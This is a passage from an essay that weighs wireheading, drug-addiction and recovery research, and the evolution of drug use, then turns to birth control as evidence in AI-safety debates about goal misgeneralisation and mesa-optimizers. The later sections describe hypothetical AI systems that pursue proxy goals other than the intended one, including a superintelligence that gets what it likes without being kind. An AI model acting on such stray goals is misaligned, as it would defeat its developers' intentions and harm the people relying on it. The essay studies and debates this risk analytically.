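Then you learn that a doctor was sending current into your brain, which would have produced the glow whoever you were with. The glow is now equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability returns to 0.5. B-19's growing interest in the hospital staff may have involved a similar mistake, although he knew about the electrodes. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this type would not wirehead, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its own aim.

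The patients show how much the word "rational" matters here. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew exactly where her sensations came from, as do most people who take a drug, but knowing this didn't remove the pull. Some optical illusions are similar, since two lines can still look unequal after one has measured them. A person can nevertheless judge the lines correctly, whereas a craving can affect what someone does before any judgement corrects it. De Font-Reaulx's account could explain why the woman begged her family to take the device away, but it needs something like Berridge's wanting to explain why she demanded it back.

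A hedonist will object to the comparison with illusions. A stick in water looks bent but is actually straight, so the appearance is wrong. When a current produces pleasure, however, the pleasure is real, and the hedonist thinks pleasure is what makes other things worth having. Learning that a doctor caused it gives you no information about the stranger, but it doesn't make the last ten minutes any less pleasant. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value need not correspond to anything outside the mind, so there is no obvious fact for the pleasure to misrepresent. He can reply that he is describing what minds aim at, not what is good. That is consistent, but then his theory doesn't explain why an artificial pleasure would be worth less.

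Hedonists can also reply by separating wanting from liking. A reward signal that makes people press a button, gamble or crave without enjoyment has no value on their view either. They can therefore agree that the woman's stimulator was ruining her life, and say this was because it made her anxious and miserable. The hard case for them would be an electrode in one of the brain's hotspots for liking that gave steady, intense pleasure with no craving or harm.

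Whether such an electrode is possible depends partly on how the brain produces pleasure. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts the view that the brain makes music, drinking and sport pleasant by adding activity in the same circuit to each with the view that different pleasures have different physical bases. Current research leans towards the first view, which makes it easier to imagine the pleasure of music without the music. It also makes it harder for a hedonist such as John Stuart Mill to claim that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others. A hedonist who accepts the first view may have to say that a person with a perfect electrode, lying in bed and enjoying nothing in particular, could be living as well as anyone. Many people would find that hard to believe, but none of Heath's patients could test it.

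## Drug use in human populations and the dispute over hijacking

Only a few dozen people have had an electrode like B-19's, but hundreds of millions have taken drugs that act on the reward system. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of these drug users whether they became dependent and whether they stopped, and the answers show how often people give up much of their lives for an artificial reward. Evolutionary researchers also disagree about whether drugs deceive the brain at all.

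### What the hijack account claims

*Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (Nesse and Berridge, 1997) gave the hijack account its standard form. Randolph Nesse is a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of emotions, and Berridge is the psychologist who separated wanting from liking. They argue that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in human evolution. These drugs bypass the systems that normally process information about what is useful, and act directly on old brain mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. A drug that produces good feelings falsely signals a fitness benefit. The signal takes over wanting as well as liking, so people may keep taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure.

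Critics objected that sex and chocolate also act on dopamine. In *Why Drugs Please Humans* (Cowles Business Media, 1998), Nesse replied that natural rewards trigger built-in mechanisms that dampen their effect, but drugs acting directly on the brain bypass those mechanisms.

Painkillers and sedatives are a harder case for Nesse, because pain and anxiety are useful signals, yet people routinely block them without harm. *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse* argues that selection favours defences that go off too often, as a good smoke alarm does, because a needless cough does little harm while a missing one can be fatal. People can therefore block many of these responses safely.

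Several predictions follow from the account:

- Purified drugs and fast routes into the body should cause more addiction than the same substance in a leaf or a weak drink.
- Some users should go on wanting a drug after they have stopped enjoying it.
- Drugs that produce pleasure should interfere with behaviour that serves fitness, even when they are medically safe.
- People should have few evolved defences against these drugs.

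Nesse and Berridge claim only that the false signal from a drug can lead to continued use, not that it will do so in everyone who tries the drug. Surveys can test the much stronger popular idea that anyone who can trigger their own reward will do little else.

### How many users become dependent

Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine*, analysed a large American survey whose participants were interviewed twice. The table shows the estimated share of users who became dependent on each drug. Drug Policy Facts, a reference website, reproduces the ten-year figures.

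| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The table doesn't include heroin. In 1994 James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler used an earlier survey of about 8,000 Americans to estimate that 23 per cent of people who had ever tried heroin had become dependent on it. Only about 1.5 per cent of the sample had tried it, so the estimate is rough.

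By these figures, about four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. But the figures count everyone who ever used the drug, including people who took it once and hardly had the chance to trigger the reward repeatedly, so they understate the risk to regular users. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users of Alcohol, Nicotine, Cannabis* (2016) points out that such research also relies on people's memories of their whole lives, and instead examines people who had used a drug weekly in the past year.

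The interviews date from the early 2000s, before fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, spread through the American drug supply, but researchers still rely on them. *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain*, a 2026 review, cites the same percentages and evidence that people who start using cannabis as teenagers are several times more likely to develop a disorder than those who start as adults.

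Dependence is also a milder condition than "doing little else". Heyman (2013) explains in *Quitting Drugs* that the surveys followed the American psychiatric manual, which listed seven signs and required three of them within a year. The signs include needing more of the drug for the same effect, withdrawal symptoms, and failing to stop after vowing to, which is the kind of reversal Ainslie means by temporary preferences. A smoker can easily meet this standard while holding a job and raising a family. A larger share of users become dependent on nicotine than on any other drug in the table, although few people would call it the most pleasurable. Nicotine is legal and cheap, and people can use it all day without becoming too intoxicated to work.

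### How many recover

Heyman compared four national surveys of psychiatric disorders in the United States, which interviewed between about 8,000 and 43,000 people each. He calculated the share of people who had recovered as

(ever dependent − dependent in the past year) / ever dependent

If 10 people in 100 had ever been dependent and 2 still were, the share who had recovered would be (10 − 2)/10, or 80 per cent. For drug disorders, this share was 57 per cent in the first survey, from the early 1980s, and 76, 83 and 81 per cent in the three later ones. Part of the increase comes from a looser definition of recovery, since the first survey required people to have no symptoms and the later ones allowed up to two. In the first survey, recovery from other psychiatric disorders did not exceed 50 per cent in any age group.

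Speed of recovery depended on the drug. Half of the people who had been dependent on cocaine had recovered within 4 years of becoming dependent. The equivalent times were 6 years for cannabis, 16 for alcohol and 30 for cigarettes. Heyman fitted each drug's results with a simple curve:

R(Y) = A(1 − e^(−rY))

R(Y) is the share of people who have recovered Y years after becoming dependent, A is the share who eventually recover, and r sets how quickly they do. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, so the curve gives 48 per cent recovered after 4 years, 68 per cent after 7 and 95 per cent after 20.

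A curve of this shape means that people who are still dependent have the same chance of recovering each year, however long they have been dependent. For cocaine the chance is about 16 per cent a year. If every additional year of use strengthened the drug's hold, the chance of recovering should fall, and on average it didn't. (The later years of the cocaine curve rest on few people, so a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.)

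White Americans recovered from cocaine dependence about twice as fast as Black Americans. Both groups were taking the same drug, so its chemistry is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in work, neighbourhood or treatment are more plausible causes.

Heyman's figures are limited because a person who has recovered from cocaine dependence may be dependent on alcohol or may relapse later, and because surveys miss people who have died. A follow-up of people in treatment gives a grimmer picture, partly because they tend to have more psychiatric problems than other users. *A 20 Year Follow Up of New York Narcotic Addicts* (Vaillant, 1973) reports on 100 male heroin users from New York over the 20 years after they first entered a federal hospital for addicts. By 1970, at least 35 had achieved stable abstinence and another 23 had died. That death rate is very high for men who were mostly young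 at the start, and it supports the prediction that such drugs damage fitness.

### Heroin in Vietnam

In 1971, US soldiers in Vietnam could easily buy cheap, pure heroin, which created an unplanned test of the effects of easy access to the drug. Most who used it smoked it. The American government feared that many veterans would be addicted, and commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what became of them.

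Robins's team interviewed 898 men who had returned in September 1971, according to *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, a review of research on recovery without treatment. Robins chose some at random from all returning enlisted men and others from a list of those who had tested positive for drugs on departure. *Vietnam*, an encyclopedia article on the study, reports that the team reached 96 per cent of the men selected. Of those whose military records showed drug use, 97 per cent admitted it, so lying probably didn't distort the results much.

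Some 43 per cent of the men had used heroin or opium in Vietnam, and 20 per cent had been addicted there. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, report that 10 per cent tried heroin in their first year home but only 1 per cent became addicted again, which is about one in twenty of those addicted in Vietnam. Robins later wrote that 12 per cent of the addicted men had relapsed, even briefly, within three years. (The encyclopedia article gives 12 per cent for the first year alone.)

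Most of the men said heroin was easy to get in the United States. About half of those addicted in Vietnam used it again at home, but most of these users did not become addicted again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one more dose will restore an addict's compulsion.

Some critics replied that the soldiers had never been addicted. Heyman answers that if recovery proves someone was never an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover. The historians' blog Points makes a better objection, that veterans had immediate access to treatment, methadone and long-term care. These services may have helped some of them, but Robins found that few entered treatment after returning, so treatment can't explain most of the recoveries.

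The soldiers' circumstances changed in other ways. The army tested their urine before they flew home, which gave them a strong reason to stop. At home heroin was weaker and more expensive, users usually injected it, and friends and employers disapproved. The men also had families, jobs and other alternatives to heroin, just as the rats that gave up cocaine had sweet water. The study can't separate these influences, because they all changed at once.

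The study supports one part of the hijack account. Nearly half of the men who used narcotics in Vietnam became addicted, about twice the share that Anthony and his colleagues estimated for American heroin users in general. Purity, price and the stress of war could each have contributed to the higher rate. But the recoveries are strong evidence against the stronger claim that people will keep pursuing an artificial reward at the expense of everything else once they have found it.

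### Drugs as plant poisons

In *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, Sullivan and Hagen (2002) rejected the idea that psychoactive drugs are new to human brains, and argued that people and their ancestors have lived with plants containing them for millions of years. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) developed the objection in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*. Nicotine, cocaine and morphine are poisons that plants evolved to avoid being eaten by animals. People seek these substances out, even though plants should not evolve defences that reward their attackers and animals should not evolve brains that reward eating poison.

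There is good evidence that nicotine defends tobacco plants against animals that eat them. When researchers altered wild tobacco plants to make less nicotine, the plants lost three times as much leaf area to animals. In another experiment, plants treated with a hormone that increased nicotine and other defences survived better where animals were feeding on them, but produced 26 per cent fewer seeds where none were. Defences that can reduce seed production this much would be unlikely to persist if they gave no protection.

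Sullivan and colleagues argue that human exposure to plant toxins is ancient, citing cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down toxins, mainly in the liver. The versions that handle plant chemicals multiplied after plants and animals moved onto land about 400 million years ago. If human ancestors had stopped eating plant toxins, random mutations should gradually have disabled the genes for these enzymes. One team sequenced 11 of the genes in 93 people of varied ancestry and compared variation that changes the enzyme with variation that doesn't. The ratio should be about 1 if changes to the enzyme are harmless. It was 0.27 overall and 0.08 for the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, so selection seems to have been removing harmful changes.

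These enzymes process a huge range of chemicals, however. They are strong evidence that human ancestors ate plant toxins, but much weaker evidence of how those toxins affected the reward system. We can infer little about how the brain will respond to injected cocaine from the liver's adaptation to small amounts of poison in leaves and fruit.

Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, propose that people evolved to regulate their intake of plant toxins, taking small amounts when the benefits outweigh the harm. They point out that people eat sugar by the tens of grams but take most drugs in milligrams. Smokers also adjust how they smoke when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, which keeps their blood nicotine fairly steady.

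Hagen and colleagues argue that such precise control near a lethal dose would be odd if drugs merely set off a mechanism for rewarding food. They put the lethal dose of nicotine for an adult at 30 to 60 milligrams, compared with the 0.5 to 2 milligrams a smoker absorbs from a cigarette. But in 2014 the pharmacologist Bernd Mayer traced the lethal figure to doubtful nineteenth-century experiments and estimated that the true dose is at least 500 milligrams. Smokers therefore have a much wider margin for error than Hagen and colleagues assume. Smokers may also keep their nicotine level steady because too little brings on withdrawal and too much makes them sick.

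A mechanism for seeking poison could evolve only if poison sometimes helped. The main benefit that Hagen and colleagues propose is protection from parasitic worms. Farmers have dewormed livestock with nicotine and with arecoline, the drug in betel nut. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars grow less efficiently on food that contains nicotine, but those infested with parasitic wasps do better on it, presumably because nicotine harms the wasps more.

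In 2014, Casey Roulette, Hagen and colleagues tested the idea among 206 Aka men, foragers in the Congo Basin. Men with more nicotine in their systems had fewer worms, and men who received a deworming drug had lower nicotine levels two weeks later than men who received a placebo. The second result is stronger evidence because it suggests that infection influences smoking, and not only the reverse. The finding needs to be replicated elsewhere, and it wouldn't show that smoking ever improved survival.

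### Why children don't smoke

Hagen and colleagues' most interesting evidence concerns age. Children love sugar, so their reward systems work. If drugs simply activate those systems, children who could get drugs should take them about as readily as adults do.

Young children hardly ever use drugs. In surveys of 85,052 drug users from several countries, almost nobody reported using tobacco, cannabis or cocaine before the age of 10. First use rose sharply from about 12, and by 20 nearly everyone who would ever try a given drug had done so. Because people may misremember, Hagen and colleagues also checked blood tests from 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10 for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A typical smoker has about 100 nanograms per millilitre, but 99.4 per cent of the children had 10 or less, a level that other people's smoke can produce. Nearly a fifth of these children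 lived with a smoker and presumably had cigarettes within reach.

Laws and parental warnings may not fully explain why drug use is rare in children and rises in adolescence, because coffee, which children can legally buy, follows the same age pattern. Hagen and colleagues conclude that children have an evolved aversion to toxins, which can damage a developing brain. Children are more sensitive than adults to at least some bitter tastes, and they refuse more foods, especially vegetables. On this view, the aversion weakens in adolescence, when the danger to development falls and the benefits of toxins may increase.

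This is a difficulty for the simplest version of the hijack account, but a defender can reply that a drug can't hijack the reward system of a child who spits it out. American children take in about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, so they will consume a drug when sugar hides the taste, though it is unclear whether they would drink less without the caffeine. Children's dislike of bitter things could therefore keep them away from drugs even if adults have no mechanism for regulating drug intake.

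The evidence on sex differences is weaker. Men smoke more than women in almost every country. Hagen and colleagues suggest that women evolved stronger defences during their childbearing years because toxins can harm a fetus or a nursing infant. Women break down nicotine faster than men, and faster still in pregnancy, but the difference disappears after menopause. Many pregnant women also develop an aversion to tobacco smoke, coffee or alcohol.

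Social rules complicate this explanation. In a large Korean study, blood or urine tests identified 50 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women as smokers, and more than half of the women who smoked hadn't admitted it. Elsewhere the gap between men and women is small, and for some drugs it has narrowed among younger people much faster than genes could change. Hagen and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to birth control and later childbearing, which let women use drugs with less risk to a child. They acknowledge that the evidence is enough to propose their explanation but not to accept it.

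### Purity and dose

Nesse accepts that drugs are old, but he considers their modern purity, availability and delivery new. He compares modern drugs to a virus against which people have not yet evolved defences. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) similarly argues that distillation and purification have developed faster than human genes could adapt. Coca leaves usually contain less than 1 per cent cocaine, so a gram of the pure drug corresponds to more than 100 grams of leaves.

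Sullivan and colleagues reply that wild tobacco generally contains more nicotine than commercial varieties. People in pre-industrial societies also used simple chemistry to release the drugs from plants and absorbed them through the cheek, which bypasses the liver. Sullivan and colleagues claim only that it is plausible that people have done this for over 100,000 years. Most of humanity had no tobacco until after 1492, and Hagen and colleagues describe human exposure to nicotine as an evolutionary novelty, so any defence against nicotine must be a general one against toxins.

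Sullivan and colleagues concede that heroin may be a mismatch, far more pleasurable than anything in ancestral environments. But they consider it a poor model for drug use in general, because in 2004 only 0.2 per cent of Americans had used heroin in the past year, compared with 34 per cent for tobacco. Most people also find their first cigarette unpleasant, which hardly resembles a false signal of a huge benefit. This is a fair criticism of any theory that treats all drug use as a search for euphoria. It is weaker against the hijack account of addiction, because Sullivan and colleagues mainly explain why people start taking drugs, not why some can't stop.

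Rare drugs have become harder to dismiss since then. Drug overdoses killed more than 100,000 Americans a year from 2021 to 2023, and most of the deaths involved synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl. Hagen and colleagues suppose that people approach an unfamiliar toxin by taking tiny amounts and gradually increasing them. Someone who buys a pill without knowing how much fentanyl it contains can't do that. Any mechanism that might regulate people's use of tobacco or betel nut fails badly here, as Nesse and Berridge would expect.

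### Genes that make drinking unpleasant

If drugs reduce fitness, selection should eventually favour people who are less drawn to them. Alcohol is the best drug to study for this effect, because people have drunk it for thousands of years and their ancestors encountered it much earlier in fermenting fruit. In 2015 Matthew Carrigan and colleagues reconstructed an ancient enzyme and concluded that a mutation about 10 million years ago made the ancestors of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas some 40 times better at breaking alcohol down. For an ape searching for ripe fruit, the smell and taste of alcohol may have been a reliable sign of calories.

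The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into harmless acetate. A variant of the gene ADH1B speeds up the first step, and a variant of ALDH2 slows down the second. Both are common in East Asia, and in some populations over a third of people carry the ALDH2 variant. It lets acetaldehyde build up after a drink, causing flushing, nausea and a racing heart. People with two copies of the ALDH2 variant almost never become alcoholics.

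One copy protects less, and social pressure can overcome that protection. In 1994 Susumu Higuchi and colleagues reported that the share of Japanese alcoholics with one copy had risen from 2.5 per cent in 1979 to 13 per cent in 1992. The population's genes can't have changed much in 13 years, so more people must have been drinking despite the discomfort.

It is less clear that alcohol caused these variants to spread. The ADH1B variant shows signs of positive selection, and in 2010 Yi Peng and colleagues estimated that it arose between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, around the time rice farming was expanding in China. Rice can be fermented, so they suggested the variant protected people from the harm of drinking. But farming also brought new diets, denser settlements and more infectious disease, any of which could have favoured it. Another proposal is that acetaldehyde protects against certain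 parasites, in which case the dislike of alcohol would be a side effect. In addition, heavy drinking often kills people after they have had children, when selection against it is weak.

Bitter taste raises the same doubt. Hagen and colleagues cite research on the gene for a bitter taste receptor, T2R38. In one study, people who could taste certain bitter compounds drank about half as much alcohol as people with two copies of the "non-taster" version. Both versions are so common that selection has probably preserved them, but nobody knows why. The receptor responds to many plant chemicals, so selection may have preserved both versions for reasons unrelated to drinking.

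## Birth control and birth rates as evidence about evolution's objective

People who use contraception usually know what it does and are content with the result. A couple who stop at two children are getting what they want, whereas a drug can lower fitness by overriding what someone usually wants. Many writers on AI safety therefore treat birth control as their clearest evidence for goal misgeneralisation, the prediction that a trained AI system will pursue a goal other than the intended one.

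### From condoms to AI

Natural selection applied the same standard, fitness, to every ancestor of everyone now alive. It eventually produced humans, who discovered genetics and worked out how to leave more copies of their genes, but mostly haven't acted on that knowledge. *A lot of people want kids*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, even though donors can have children that someone else will raise. People compete far harder for promotions and places at famous universities than for the chance to donate. Even most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children.

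One exception is a man who had fathered at least 550 children through sperm donation when a Dutch court ordered him to stop donating in 2023. His case shows that an ordinary man can have hundreds of children this way, though few men want to.

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which imagines agents that care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, so they wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control. They would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and would give up candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing.

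In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues restated the idea in the language of machine learning. They called the training process a base optimizer and the standard it applies a base objective. Sometimes training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimizer and its goal a mesa-objective. In these terms, evolution is a base optimizer, fitness is its base objective, and humans are mesa-optimizers with other goals.

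In 2022, Soares added a claim about timing, which Cannell (2023) quotes and disputes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Soares argued that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, since they can't reason about fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about it, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to leap ahead in a similar way, while whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable fails to keep up.

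Most people do want children, but this wish may itself be a proxy for fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would accept it once it was cheap and proven. If so, parents would give up passing on their genes to satisfy their wish for children. In his 2022 essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares similarly asks readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of everything they see if that raised their fitness. He suspects that people who hesitate aren't counting their future descendants.

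Sweeteners, the other standard example, are weaker evidence. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that selection favoured reproduction, and calories only as a means to it. Where food is plentiful, a strong taste for sugar makes people obese and can reduce their fertility, so replacing sugar with sucralose might increase fitness. The benefit may be small. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight, because trials had found only modest short-term weight loss. Even so, eating sucralose doesn't stop people from having children, whereas contraception directly prevents births.

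### Falling births in a growing population

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world's population at 8.2 billion and average fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself. More than half of countries were below that level, and nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, were below 1.4. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

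*A lot of people want kids* mentions falling birth rates as further evidence that people don't pursue fitness, but the average person today has about as many surviving children as the average forager did. Women in earlier societies gave birth more often, though nearly half of their children died before adulthood. Since the world's population hardly grew for most of prehistory, the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to adulthood. At today's birth and death rates, the figure is also slightly more than two.

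The number of children people could raise has increased. The Hutterites, a North American religious community who farm together and long rejected birth control, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century, and most of them survived. Many couples with two children could afford several more. The gap between how many children people have and how many they could raise is therefore better evidence about their goals than the birth rate alone.

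At least in modern Sweden, small families bring people advantages they value but reduce their fitness. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson examined whether small families could be a good long-term strategy because parents invest more in each child. They used the records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People from smaller families did better at school and earned more. But their families didn't make up the difference in later generations, so parents who had fewer children ended up with fewer descendants.

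Birth rates began to fall before modern contraceptives existed. In France, the decline began in the late eighteenth century, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. The cost of raising children, women's education and ideas about the proper size of a family affect how many children people want. Contraception makes it easier to act on one of several competing preferences, so how much people use it doesn't show how strongly they want children.

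### Eight billion people as a success

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, draws the opposite conclusion from the example. He argues that if fitness is the standard, humans have one of the best scores of any recent species. There are perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so people outnumber them by at least 27,000 to one. In his view, a real failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If this had happened to intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, archaeologists would find the ruins of their cities, but they have found none.

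Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals fail to reproduce. Selection can favour some individuals only if others fail, so he judges success by the species. He also believes that some people have always pursued something close to fitness, citing the nobility's concern with bloodlines and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. If other drives had begun to fail too often, selection would have made such people more common.

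The missing ruins are only weak evidence that intelligence seldom leads to extinction, because intelligence may seldom evolve at all, which would also leave no ruins. Cannell acknowledges a further problem, that people can only look for ruins on a planet where their own species survived.

His critics' main objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large populations. One commenter on his essay describes a gene whose carriers reproduce more than others, but which makes everybody in the species reproduce less. Suppose the species reproduces asexually and carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. While the gene is rare, each non-carrier leaves 1.2 offspring and the population grows. When nearly everybody has the gene, each non-carrier leaves 0.6 and each carrier 0.66, so the population shrinks by about a third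 every generation. The gene still spreads, so selection can drive a species to extinction.

Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, which can limit genes of this kind. His critics answer that selection within a species is far stronger. They seem right about the biology, and population size is a poor measure of what selection favoured. But this doesn't refute his practical point, because AI developers care about what happens to people. An AI system whose goals differed from theirs in the way human goals differ from fitness might still give them most of what they want, just as humans have made billions of copies of their genes.

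The main disagreement is whether it would continue to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have accepted every technology that offered more of what they like, including sex without reproduction, and that each one further weakens the link between what people like and genetic fitness. More capable minds can reach more situations in which pursuing a proxy no longer serves its goal. If a superintelligent AI cared about kindness in the way people care about genetic fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would invent a way to get what it likes without being kind, just as birth control lets people have sex without reproducing.

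Cannell answers that none of this has happened yet. A prediction that humans will abandon their DNA can't be evidence that goals formed by selection fail, because it assumes that they fail. This is fair, but he can't count future success either, and effective, cheap contraception has been widely available for only two or three generations.

Another commenter noticed a deeper problem with judging success by evolution's objective. The history of life so far is what we would expect whether evolution rewards copies of genes made of DNA or copies of the same information in any material, because the two standards have always given the same result. If people someday moved their minds onto computers and kept a digital record of their genomes, that would be a total failure by the first standard but might be a triumph by the second.

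Natural selection may also reverse the fall in births. Groups and individuals who want many children contribute more people to the next generation, and the wish is partly heritable. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page calculated that this inheritance should gradually push fertility back up in countries where it is now low. This takes many generations, during which customs and technology can change again. It also works by replacing people who don't want children with people who do, without changing the goals of people already alive.

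### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, questioned the premise in 2023. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait itself is what selection acts on. Suppose a light-coloured moth has 300 offspring and 1 per cent survive, so that its fitness is 3. In a sooty city, dark colouring hides a moth from birds and raises its fitness to 4. If the two kinds start out equally common, then after seven generations the ratio of dark to light is

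(4/3)⁷ ≈ 7.5

and dark moths make up 88 per cent of the population. Then the air gets cleaner, and selection favours light moths instead. The calculation used fitness both times, but the trait that selection produced was first one colour and then its opposite.

Sotala compares this with a breeder who likes pale moths and lets only those reproduce. Genes for paleness then have the highest fitness by definition, yet it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once all the plants are trees, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit.

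On this view, selection gave people a mixture of desires, including for sex and for children, and they still have it. Sotala points out that foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended this way. Farmers wanted more children because children were useful workers. Sotala cites Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to foragers' habits, in which case small families may be an old response to circumstances. A 2022 survey in Michigan found that about 22 per cent of adults neither had children nor wanted any. It is hard to describe the other 78 per cent as having lost evolution's goal.

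The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that shifting targets are normal in reinforcement learning too. A program that learns Go by playing against other programs may earn reward from a tactic only until its opponents learn to counter it. The favoured behaviour changes, but the standard, winning, stays the same. He also thinks the comparison with a breeder is misleading, because a breeder's taste exists before selection begins and determines which moths survive, whereas in nature survival determines which colour spreads.

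Sotala answered that some biological reversals are more than changes of tactics. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can wipe out their competitors. When only immune bacteria remain, the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it and later the antidote. Making poison then becomes an advantage again. He compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning. The comparison is strained, because bacteria that leave more copies spread at every stage of the cycle. His better point is that a Go program can represent winning from the start, whereas selection never worked on a brain that represented fitness.

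In the same exchange, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument but rejected a strong one. The weak version is that a goal acquired in one environment persists when its consequences change, so training a system to pursue a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will pursue it in another. The strong version is that human behaviour no longer has any connection to what selection favoured, and that the same will probably happen with AI. He rejected this because most people still want children and look after them.

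Gao doubts that the two versions differ much. Some drives, such as breathing, produce a fixed behaviour, but people can act on abstract ones, such as curiosity or the fear of death, in many ways. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people eradicated smallpox, out of motives their ancestors had shared. Because the same drive can lead to very different actions, there is good reason to expect surprises from a capable system, but the smallpox case shows that they need not be bad.

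### A brain that learns afresh each generation

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope objects that each person's brain learns from birth until death, so modern people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the present one. If a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the first 20 years of life. Evolution meanwhile takes one small step, and what the brain learned is lost at death unless other people have picked it up. An ancestral forager and a modern city dweller are thus two separate training runs of similar learning systems on different data. A difference in their behaviour therefore doesn't show that either of them learned one goal and then misapplied it.

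Evolution shaped the brain's reward system but had no way to monitor or correct the values a person went on to learn. AI training usually directly adjusts the behaviour developers care about. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons, developers would have to build a second learning process whose training signal didn't include human values, then run it without supervision for billions of times more steps than their own process. He considers this an obviously dangerous way to build AI.

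He concludes that the human case tells us nothing about AI, because evolution's peculiar arrangement predicts the result whether or not training in general produces stray goals. Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that training generally leaves systems with goals their developers didn't intend. If people's indifference to fitness had a probability of 0.9 on that theory and 0.3 otherwise, observing it would raise the 50 per cent to

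(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 75 per cent

If it had a probability of 0.9 either way, as Pope holds in effect, the figure would stay at 50.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raised two objections. The first is that people would have been reassured if humans had turned out to deliberately maximise their own fitness, so the opposite result has to be at least somewhat worrying. This is correct as a matter of probability, but the size of the effect depends on how likely the reassuring result was beforehand. Pope considers it almost impossible, which would make the effect negligible. For example, if that result had a 1 per cent chance and would have lowered the 50 per cent above to 10, observing the expected result would raise it only to 50.4.

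Mowshowitz also objects that Pope's explanation isn't comforting. If a mind's values depend on the details of its data and training, developers who keep building more capable systems by new methods will keep getting new values. Pope found this baffling, since a system's values have to come from its training somehow, and developers choose the training. But developers can choose the data without knowing what it will produce, and we can't learn from the human case how well they will predict that.

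Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputed Pope's account of history. Animals have many ways of passing on what they learn, from teaching and imitation to hormones in the womb and dams that later beavers inherit. About 10 per cent of the cells in two regions of the monkey's brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests that they support learning by imitation. If earlier animals could already transmit so much, the loss of knowledge at death can't easily explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Kulveit suspects that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread according to their own selection pressures. He thinks nobody understands that change well enough to rule out something similar with AI.

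Like Pope, Kulveit is suspicious of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, and his account also weakens the argument from contraception. He notes that evolution kept the brains of every other species roughly in line with its objective. If ideas about family size spread because people copy their neighbours, then culture partly explains low birth rates, which makes them weaker evidence about how selection on a brain forms goals.

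Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and AI training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which makes small changes to a model's internal numbers to improve its score. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that love and friendship evolved because people had to find mates and cooperate in small groups, while current AI systems learn from artificial problems and from imitating human writing. This argument answers anyone who assumes that a difference from evolution must be good news. It also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's use of contraception as evidence, because each difference makes evolution a less reliable guide to AI, whether the comparison suggests a good outcome or a bad one.

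### How much one species can show

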